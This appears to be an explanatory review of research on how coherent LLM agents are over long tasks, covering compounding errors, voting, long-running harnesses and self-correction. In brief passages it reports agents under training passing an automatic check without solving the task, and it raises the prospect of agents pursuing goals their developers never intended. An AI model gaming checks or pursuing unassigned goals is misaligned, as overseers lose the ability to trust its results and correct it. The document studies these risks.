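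Models' preferences predict some of their other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but that preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. However, the behaviours that preferences predicted are close to stating a preference.

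Preferences measured in one setting predict a model's choices less well in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to the other player's payoff and to the environment in standard preference tests than in strategic games. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe models' later actions substantially better than the preferences they state. Watching a refund agent handle cases should therefore predict how it will treat customers better than asking it what it values.

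### Why a ranking is not a purpose

Even small models are now highly consistent within one subject. Zhou and Ackerman's rankings predicted 93.6 per cent of choices for Qwen3.5 9B, about the same as for much larger models. Models are still inconsistent when the choice is close, the options are altered or the setting is new. Nobody seems to have run the same test on models from both 2024 and 2026, so the speed of improvement is unknown.

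The preference ranking also depends as much on the character a model is playing as on the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician and fitted a new ranking for each one. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, steered models toward the opinions of different groups by putting example answers in the prompt. Models given mutually consistent examples did about eight percentage points better on opinion surveys than models given equally accurate but inconsistent ones. The prompt can therefore supply both the values and some of their coherence. The claim that models' preferences depend on the prompt is right in this respect, although the default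 character has a fairly stable ranking of its own.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would not amount to unity of purpose, because it shows which of two outcomes a model picks when offered both, not whether the model will look for ways to bring one about. The fitted ranking is also too complicated to count as a single goal, since it uses an average and a variance for each of 500 outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman's rankings also did not predict how well a model would work, even when the prompt named the outcome at stake.

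## Technical sources of incoherence and attempts to remove them

Much of the inconsistency in these tests has known technical causes, and engineers have proposed a remedy for each. Mei Davis's refund could go wrong in at least seven ways:

| Source | What can go wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | One run opens with "Certainly", another with "Unfortunately" | Temperature zero, or a vote among several samples |
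| Rounding on shared servers | The same request gets a different reply at a busy hour | Calculations that don't depend on how busy the server is |
| Uneven use of a long context | The agent overlooks the returns policy once the window holds 200 messages | Short contexts that hold only what the step needs |
| Context resets and summaries | A summary leaves out that she can't both return and exchange | Files outside the context window |
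| No learning between sessions | Tomorrow's agent repeats today's mistake | Written rules that every new session reads |
| Hand-offs between agents | The agent that books the return never hears that her address is wrong | Written briefs, and checks on the work that comes back |
| Compounding errors | One wrong sum spoils every step that builds on it | A vote at every step, or training on long tasks |

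Some of these remedies work almost perfectly on a narrow problem. Those meant for long, open-ended work have much less evidence behind them.

### Random draws and rounding

Replies vary even at temperature zero, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, explains why. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

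A language model can give different replies to the same prompt because a server handles many users' requests together, in a batch, and splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes. The number of other people using the service therefore changes the order of addition, and with it the rounding. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply builds on it. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical.

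The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which rules out some of the fastest methods for small batches. A forum summary under the same title, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports 80 different replies at temperature zero before the change and one after it, with somewhat slower inference. According to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, the replies before the change matched for 102 tokens and then diverged, whereas an agent's run can contain tens of thousands of tokens.

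This solves the rounding problem, but it does little for coherence. If all randomness were removed from the store's agent that has a 60 per cent chance of success on every case, it would always succeed on about 60 per cent of the exact prompts it receives and always fail on the others. Its outcome consistency would rise from 0.04 to 1, but no more customers would get their money, and a single added comma could still turn a success into a failure. Engineers would benefit most, because they could replay a failed run exactly and find the step where it went wrong.

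### The arithmetic of compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that errors doom any model that generates text one token at a time. In posts reproduced on the Japanese-language page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he defined e as the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Training can reduce e, he wrote, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He still called such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

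Ord's half-life model applies the same formula to agents. With accuracy p per step and no recovery from errors, an agent completes n steps half the time when p^n = 1/2, or n = ln 0.5 / ln p:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

LeCun argues that at any fixed accuracy per step below 100 per cent, a long enough task will almost certainly fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. A rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Both points are correct, so whether optimism is justified depends on how far developers can keep reducing the error rate.

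*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues that the scaling laws relating a model's performance to its size and training prevent language models from reducing the uncertainty of their predictions nearly enough for scientific work. As an invented example, if error fell in proportion to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of weights, a model would have to be ten billion times larger to make a tenth as many errors. This is a serious argument against relying on size, but a weaker one against relying on changes in how developers train models or on software that catches errors after the model makes them.

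The formula also fails when an agent can notice and repair its errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in trained systems with a checker. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself.

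Suppose an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs it with probability r before it does any harm. The chance of a lasting error is then e(1 − r) per step. If e is 1 per cent and r is 90 per cent, that chance is 0.1 per cent. Repair therefore raises the number of steps the agent can complete half the time from 69 to 693, even though it makes errors just as often. Such repair is one possible reason for the falling hazard rate in METR's data.

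Errors could also make later errors more likely. Some of LeCun's defenders argue that each mistake takes the text further from anything in the training data. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replies that unfamiliar text need not be false or incoherent. Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment to test what models do after a mistake.

### What models do after a mistake

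Their task requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. In the main test, models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy fell as the runs went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

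To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the record had no errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. But when the record contained errors, accuracy dropped further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation, since a wrong answer is more likely to follow other wrong answers.

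Reasoning training removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Training for success may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. Or the models may have ignored their old answers, since their reasoning never referred to them. If so, the result may not carry over to longer work, where an agent has to build on its earlier decisions. In Menon and colleagues' fund simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble correcting another model's bad trades even with extended reasoning, which gives some reason to doubt that the result will carry over.

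Reasoning also allowed models to complete more steps in one answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. At 80 per cent accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error per 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one per 540. On a test of single steps, they would score 99.99 and 99.8 per cent, a difference few people would notice.

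These models are all from 2025, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing long real-world work. Still, the experiment separates two similar-looking problems. Increasing model size mostly eliminated the loss of accuracy caused by a long context, but it did not reduce the loss caused by a model's own errors. This supports the claim that scale alone won't make agents coherent. A change in training did eliminate the second loss, which supports the closing-gap view.

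### Voting on a million steps

Another approach is to accept the model's error rate and correct errors from outside the model, as engineers do for computer memory and data transmission. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Earlier work had found that reasoning models usually succeed with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate falls to zero.

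Meyerson and colleagues' system makes a fresh call to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position. The system samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. If each sample is right with probability p, above one half, and all the wrong samples agree with each other (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

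1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With a p of 99.9 per cent and a k of 3, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 99.9 per cent. Without voting, it would be 0.999^1,048,575, which is effectively zero. At this accuracy, raising k by one allows a task about a thousand times as long with the same chance of success. In the full test, with k set to 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini solved the puzzle without an error.

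Majority voting has to take place at every step. If a single call had to make 1,000 moves with 99 per cent accuracy on each, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, so the correct answer could not gain a lead in the vote. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only a little when each answer covered many steps.

Repeated errors are a bigger threat to the method because voting, like averaging, reduces variance but not bias. If the model picks the right move 40 per cent of the time at some step and the same wrong move the other 60 per cent, the vote will be right only 23 per cent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found steps where errors clustered for no apparent reason, including one that took 18 rounds to settle. They reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since the error rate rose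 from around one in a thousand to about one in ten when answers were much longer than usual.

The system needed at least three million calls to solve a puzzle that, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, a program could solve directly. They supplied the strategy and the division into steps themselves. The result shows that a small, unreliable model can carry out a known plan of almost any length, but not that a model can find the plan or that most useful work splits into steps this small.

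### Files, briefs and checks

Real projects also continue after the context window is full. Chen and colleagues separate three things that people often confuse: how much text a model can take in at once, how many steps a task needs, and whether information survives from one session to the next. A larger context window helps only with the first. When the window fills, software commonly replaces older messages with a summary, a process called *compaction*. The software has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need, and whatever the summary leaves out is lost.

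*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Salesforce that stores everything important outside the model's context. A timer starts a new session at intervals. In each session, the main agent reads the plan, the human's standing decisions and a short file on the state of the project. It then decides what to do, assigns the work to other agents and updates the file, and the software doesn't let the session end until it has. It never reads more than forty lines of any log, and other agents summarize the rest.

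Nijkamp and colleagues tested it on one project, reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning. The agent worked for ten days while a human checked in once a day. It went through 47 context resets and reproduced the result at two model sizes, using 2,215 of its 3,000 permitted hours of processor time. They report that it never lost track of what it was doing.

The human had a larger role than one check a day suggests, since the agent referred 25 questions to the human and nine decisions were the human's alone. In 30 reviews, a separate session with no memory of the conversation examined the plans and evidence and made seven critical findings. In one case, it found that the agents under training could pass an automatic check without solving the task.

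Hand-offs also caused trouble. Three sessions of worker agents had tried to speed up a training job and left it at 958 seconds per step, without diagnosing why it was slow. The main agent then ranked six hypotheses and sent one worker new directions every thirty minutes, and the time per step fell to 180 seconds. The workers' knowledge probably hadn't changed much, so most of the improvement must have come from better coordination.

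The agent's weights stayed the same throughout, so anything it "learned" was in its files. Nijkamp and colleagues call this accumulation rather than learning. Writing a rule down makes it available to later sessions but doesn't guarantee that they will follow it. In one episode, a worker stopped while the job it was watching was still running, which left a machine idle. The harness added a rule to every worker's instructions, but the problem happened again. It went away only when the software prevented workers from stopping in that situation.

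This is good evidence that an agent can work coherently for ten days, but it comes from a single campaign that the harness's own developers ran and reported. They did not repeat it with a simpler harness or a weaker model, so we can't tell which parts mattered.

### Training on long work

Developers can also train the model itself on longer tasks. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) builds its training data from pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit to a software project for review. It links up to five requests that build on one another. The agent works through them in order and starts each stage with its code from the previous one, including any mistakes it made.

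After fine-tuning on only 239 of these runs, averaging 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, GLM-4.6 scored 47 per cent higher on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with tools. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10 to 14.7 per cent, for example. GLM-4.6, rather than a stronger model, generated the runs and graded them against the programmers' real code, with up to three rounds of feedback. Apparently it could already do such work some of the time, and training made it do so more often, as the closing-gap view predicts.

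Training may also substitute for size. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, the Agents-A1 Team (2026) trained a model with 35 billion weights on runs that averaged 45,000 tokens and included failed attempts as well as successful ones. They report that it beats models with a trillion weights on five benchmarks and is competitive on three more. But several of these benchmarks consist of hard science questions rather than long jobs. Stronger models also produced some of the training runs, so part of the small model's ability may come from larger ones.

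In both papers, the developers report their own benchmark scores, and a score can rise because of greater knowledge, so neither gain is a clean measure of coherence. Still, the gains weaken the argument that only larger models can do longer tasks.

### Whether the scaffold's coherence belongs to the agent

Nijkamp and colleagues conclude that the ability to run for days comes from the harness, not the model. Someone who expects the incoherence to last could readily accept this conclusion.

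This makes no difference to a store that wants its refunds handled, but it matters more to someone who asks whether an agent might pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The files in a harness contain a goal that people assigned, and people can read and change them. In the Hanoi system, each call handles a single move, though the whole system makes a million moves toward one end. Meyerson and colleagues see this as a safety advantage, because a call given so little information is easier to audit and has less opportunity to collude with others. Coherence of this kind shows that agents can be competent over long periods, but it is little evidence of whether they have aims of their own.

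The distinction between model and scaffold may not last, though. Agents already write software, and a scaffold is software. Nijkamp and colleagues' agent wrote many of the notes that kept it on course. An agent that can set up its own files and checks could use them to pursue any goal, including one its developers never intended. Training on long runs also teaches the model habits that the scaffold used to supply. It would then make little sense to credit coherence to the model or the scaffold alone, and the useful test would be to remove the scaffold and see what the agent does.

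### Open-ended work and actions that cannot be undone

In all the successes so far, the work could be checked against a known answer. The Hanoi agents had a strategy with one correct move at each step, the pull requests came with the programmers' finished code, and the ten-day project aimed at a result that others had already published. An agent asked to improve a company's reputation has no known answer to check against. Reviewers can still look for flaws, but those that run on the same model may share the mistaken belief that caused the error. None of the remedies reliably removes an error shared by every sample and reviewer.

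Irreversible actions are a harder problem still, because the agent can't repair its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues recommend self-correction for tasks where mistakes are "acceptable and easy to undo", but mistakes in many of an agent's most useful actions are neither. Suppose an agent errs on 1 per cent of steps and repairs 90 per cent of its errors, but 50 of the 1,000 steps in a task are irreversible payments, emails or deletions. It would finish without a lasting error 23 per cent of the time (0.999^950 × 0.99^50). Even perfect repair on the other 950 steps would raise this only to about 60 per cent.

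Checking before acting helps more. Taking a vote among repeated samples on a proposed payment takes only computing time. If the errors were independent, requiring a lead of three votes would cut a 1 per cent error rate to about one in a million. But the errors often aren't independent. If the record wrongly shows that Davis's bottle has arrived back at the warehouse, every sample is likely to approve the refund.

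The other protection is to have a person make certain kinds of decision instead of the agent. Nijkamp and colleagues listed these kinds in advance. Each such decision can hold up the work until someone responds, which could take a day in their project, and the list won't include irreversible actions that nobody foresaw.

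## Whether self-correction makes agents more consistent

An agent that repairs 90 per cent of its errors can complete ten times as many steps as one that repairs none, by the arithmetic of the previous section, but it has to find an error before it can repair it. Suppose the refund agent has calculated that Mei Davis's return would save her $50.04, when the correct amount is $54.04. Its scaffold might prompt it to check its work without giving it any new information, which researchers call *intrinsic self-correction*. It might get outside feedback, such as an error message from a payment system that has compared the amount with the order. Or its developers might have trained it to check itself as it reasons, so that it redoes the calculation before it answers.

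### When a second look does harm

A review can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. If A is the accuracy before the review, r the share of wrong answers it repairs and s the share of right answers it spoils, the accuracy afterwards is

A(1 − s) + (1 − A)r

Suppose an agent reviews its answers, correcting a share r of the wrong ones and spoiling a share s of the right ones, where r is 40 per cent and s is 5 per cent. An agent with an accuracy of 60 per cent gains 16 percentage points and loses 3, so it rises to 73 per cent. An agent with an accuracy of 95 per cent gains 2 points and loses 4.75, so it falls to 92.25 per cent. Review lowers accuracy when the agent starts above r/(r + s), which is about 89 per cent here.

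If the two rates stay the same, further rounds of review move every agent toward the break-even point. The weaker agent goes from 73 to 80 and then 84 per cent, and the stronger one from 92.25 to 90.7 per cent. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes review with the same two rates and notes that Liu and Meng (2026) independently built them into a model of repeated revision. In practice, *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rarely kept rising after the first round or two and often fluctuated.

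A review's value therefore depends on how well the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer that changes both equally often can't repair a larger share than it spoils, so it does harm once the agent is right more than half the time. More accurate agents also need better reviewers. At an accuracy of 99 per cent, a review that repairs 40 per cent of errors does harm if it spoils more than about one right answer in 250. This is a problem for agents that review their own work, because in the Princeton tests agents improved less at telling their successes from their failures than at the tasks themselves.

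### Feedback from outside

Feedback helps because the model no longer has to detect its failures on its own. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempted a task, learned whether it had failed, and wrote a short note on what went wrong to read before its next attempt. In one simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from a desk that had a lamp on it, looked for a lamp at another desk, and failed. Its note recorded where the lamp was, and the next attempt succeeded. Over 12 trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 such household tasks.

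The method also raised GPT-4's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 80 to 91 per cent. Although the agent wrote the tests itself, running its code against them gave it new information.

On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
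| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Reflection alone hurt performance, apparently because the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct and kept editing it. Each eight-point gap is only four problems, so this is weak evidence by itself, but later studies found the same pattern.

Unreliable feedback can also do harm. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the method lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1 to 77.1 per cent. About 16 per cent of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. A refund agent would have a similar problem with work that is hard to test. If its email promised Davis something the store doesn't offer, a payment system that can reject wrong sums wouldn't catch the mistake.

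### Review without new information

Some early reports of self-correction depended on researchers using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction without that help by asking a model to answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and then answer again.

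On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after it reviewed its answers once, and to 89 per cent after a second review. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to stop the reviews, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell further on a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one review. They suggest that the wrong options often seemed relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushed it toward one of them.

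*MatSciBench* (2025) later found a smaller loss on materials science questions. Across five models without extended reasoning, review made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 points on hard ones. The break-even argument predicts the larger drop on easy questions, because a model gets more of them right and so has more correct answers that review can make wrong.

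Newer models are better at correcting themselves, especially on tasks where an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks that included logical formulas. The model had to label each variable true or false so that the whole formula was true, which is hard to do but easy to check. Reviewing its own answers raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy from 60.7 to 82.9 per cent. Averaged across the models, review helped on every benchmark.

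Self-correction didn't help every model on every task. In a word game where players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell. In a survey of long tasks published in July 2026, Chen and colleagues still concluded that unaided review doesn't reliably improve reasoning. That is a fair summary of the evidence overall, but it is too pessimistic about tasks where a model can check its work against explicit rules.

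### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training could make a model improve its answers when it reviewed them, where before it had made them worse. They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections, but the model mostly learned to leave its answers alone, or to fix the kinds of mistakes in the examples instead of the ones it now made. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to give a better first answer and then change nothing.

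Their solution had two stages. In the first stage, they rewarded the second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have given, so that there were still mistakes to fix. In the second stage, they rewarded both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a matching penalty for the reverse.

Kumar and colleagues and Stav and colleagues both give repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. Dividing by the number of wrong and right first answers gives the rates r and s:

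| | Accuracy before and after review | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (s) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, maths, before training | 52.6% → 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, maths, after training | 60.0% → 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, logical formulas | 60.7% → 82.9% | 57.5% | 0.7% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% → 34.5% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34% |
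| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 88% |

Training helped Gemini 1.5 Flash mainly by stopping it from changing right answers to wrong ones, since the share of errors it corrected rose only a little. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that some methods with high rates of self-correction had worse final accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro Preview spoiled few right answers even without special training for this test, but its accuracy was already close to the level at which review spoils as many answers as it corrects, so review raised it by only about one percentage point.

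Stronger models' errors may also be harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models answered 94 per cent of questions correctly and repaired 16.7 per cent of its errors, while the two weaker models repaired 27 and 29 per cent. Review would raise the strongest model's accuracy only if it turned fewer than about 1 per cent of the model's right answers into wrong ones. The model's repair rate is uncertain, however, because it made few errors.

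### Why models overlook their own errors

A model that fails to correct an error may not know the right answer, or it may know it and not use it. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest case, the text said that 1 + 1 is 3. He defined the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

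A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when the error it has to correct is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error, but 28 per cent of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average blind spot was about 65 per cent for 14 openly available models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41 per cent.

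Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 got 91.6 per cent of maths problems right after an error in its own reply and 88.9 per cent after one in the user's message. Qwen3-32B can work with or without extended reasoning, using the same weights. After its own errors, it was right 4.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 89.4 per cent with it. Adding "Wait" after the error, with reasoning still off, raised accuracy from 4.5 to 79.3 per cent, so the model evidently already had most of the necessary knowledge.

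Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting their own mistakes. In several ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. This fits Sinha and colleagues' experiment, in which reasoning training stopped a model's earlier mistakes from causing new ones.

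But Tsui had inserted most of these errors, and models may find their own harder to recognize. He also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When he presented these as the user's mistakes, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent, though they may have known enough to catch more. The 65 per cent figure comes from inserted errors, so it doesn't show how often models fail to correct themselves in real use.

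In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) later put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check it. They also presented the same claim as a user message, a tool output or a memory entry. In most settings, these changes raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. The effect was weaker in the two reasoning models, one of which already rejected 77 per cent of the false claims in its own reasoning.

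Part of this effect comes from repeating the claim, which directs the model to the part it needs to check. The researchers found that setting the claim apart, without attributing it to anyone else, accounted for some of the increase. They counted only explicit rejections, although models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. If a model silently corrects a refund, the correction is still useful to Davis, but an engineer who later reads the log won't learn that anything went wrong.

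The results suggest that an agent's work should go to a reviewer that sees it as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing the work in a fresh session, much as Nijkamp and colleagues' harness did on its ten-day project. This may remove the blind spot, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

### Accuracy can rise while consistency falls

Most of these studies measure average accuracy. Kumar, Tsui, Stav and their colleagues ran their main tests at temperature zero, so their results don't show whether self-correction makes repeated runs agree.

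Better accuracy doesn't guarantee it. Take the store's two agents that each succeed 60 per cent of the time, and apply the review that repairs 40 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones. If it does so at random on each run, then:

| | Accuracy | Outcome consistency before review | Outcome consistency after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 60% of cases every time | 60% → 73% | 1 | 0.50 |
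| Has a 60% chance on every case | 60% → 73% | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The first agent used to fail the same cases every time. After the review, it succeeds at each of them 40 per cent of the time and occasionally fails a case it used to solve, so it is more accurate but much less predictable. The second agent becomes both more accurate and more predictable. If the review fixed the same cases and broke the same cases on every run, the first agent would stay perfectly consistent.

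The most relevant measurement is still Hägele and colleagues' experiment with larger reasoning budgets, which slightly lowered error-incoherence for most models. If the total error also fell, variance must have fallen too, so longer reasoning did more than turn variance into bias. A better test of backtracking would sample each question many times, add "Wait" to half the replies, and compare how much the final answers vary.

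### Reflection on goals

An agent can also reflect on its aims. Suppose the store has told its refund agent to please customers and to save money. A customer returns a bottle that is scratched but usable, and the agent notices that the two aims conflict. It might settle on a rule, such as refunding any item with visible damage. There is no answer key to show whether this rule is a repair or a mistake. We can still check whether the agent would settle on the same rule on another run or with a differently worded prompt, and whether it would keep applying it.

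Reflection could make an agent more consistent within a session without making it more consistent across sessions. Suppose the agent favours the customer 55 per cent of the time. If it decides each case separately, two decisions agree about half the time. If it instead picks a rule at the start of each session and keeps to it, all the decisions in a session agree, but decisions from two different sessions still agree only about half the time. The agent would appear to have firm principles in any one session, but a customer who came back the next day might find it following the opposite rule.

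None of these studies of self-correction tests whether a model's resolution of such conflicts lasts, so the evidence is indirect. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it reasoned before each answer, but its answers still conflicted. However, they asked for its attitude, not for a rule it would follow afterwards. In tests of six leading models, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own error need not match its accuracy and confidence in other sessions. A model's explanation of its aims might also hold only for the session in which it gives it, but the study was about errors.

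An agent loses whatever it has resolved when its context window ends, unless something stores it. Reflexion's notes survived from one attempt to the next because the scaffold saved up to three of them as text. A file could preserve a rule about refunds in the same way, but later sessions might not follow it, as happened in Nijkamp and colleagues' project. They might also question the rule. In Chen, Su and colleagues' experiment, models asked to audit a claim were often more likely to reject it when it appeared as a memory entry than when it appeared in their own reasoning. But those claims were false, and models might be less likely to reject a sensible rule.

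Training can preserve a way of thinking more firmly. More than 98 per cent of the examples in Tsui's fine-tuning experiment came from subjects other than maths, yet the model became better at correcting its own errors in maths. Training had instilled a habit of checking that carried over between subjects. Developers could also try to train a model to resolve conflicts between aims in a stable way, perhaps using its own reflections. Kumar and colleagues could let their model generate its own corrections because they had the right answers and could use them to decide which corrections to reward. For a conflict between pleasing customers and saving money, someone would first have to decide which resolution to reward.

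## Incoherent humans and organizations as a comparison

A clerk who has to please customers and save the store money may favor the customers on Monday and the store on Tuesday. People are inconsistent like this all the time, yet they run hospitals and build aircraft. Sohl-Dickstein takes human inconsistency as a reason to doubt that greater intelligence brings coherence. His critics point out that this inconsistency hasn't stopped humans from dominating every other species.

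### A survey of sixty entities

Fourteen people took part in the survey that Sohl-Dickstein ran for his 2023 essay. All had or were working toward a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Hägele and colleagues, who reprinted the survey in 2026, count 15 subjects because one person both listed the organisms and ranked the entities by intelligence.

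Raters judging intelligence were told to consider an entity's capability and ignore how effectively it uses that capability. Raters judging coherence were given the question in three phrasings. They had to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, shuffled the list for each of them and asked each to judge only intelligence or only coherence.

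He then averaged the ranks. Among living creatures (including people), organizations and AI models, each taken separately, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Jakub Kraus, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, describes the correlation as strong for living creatures and AI models and moderate for organizations. Raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures at the same level of intelligence.

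Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment with suggestive results. The trends were larger than the standard errors, which estimate how much the average ranks would change with different raters. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have been ranking different things even if the standard errors were small.

### Why capable things may look incoherent

Raters may see more inconsistency in some things simply because those things do more. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* compares a person who runs the heater with the window open to a thermostat that does the same. The person seems disorganized, but nobody expects a thermostat to close a window. Sohl-Dickstein himself raises a similar doubt, writing that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand fewer of their actions because crows are smarter.

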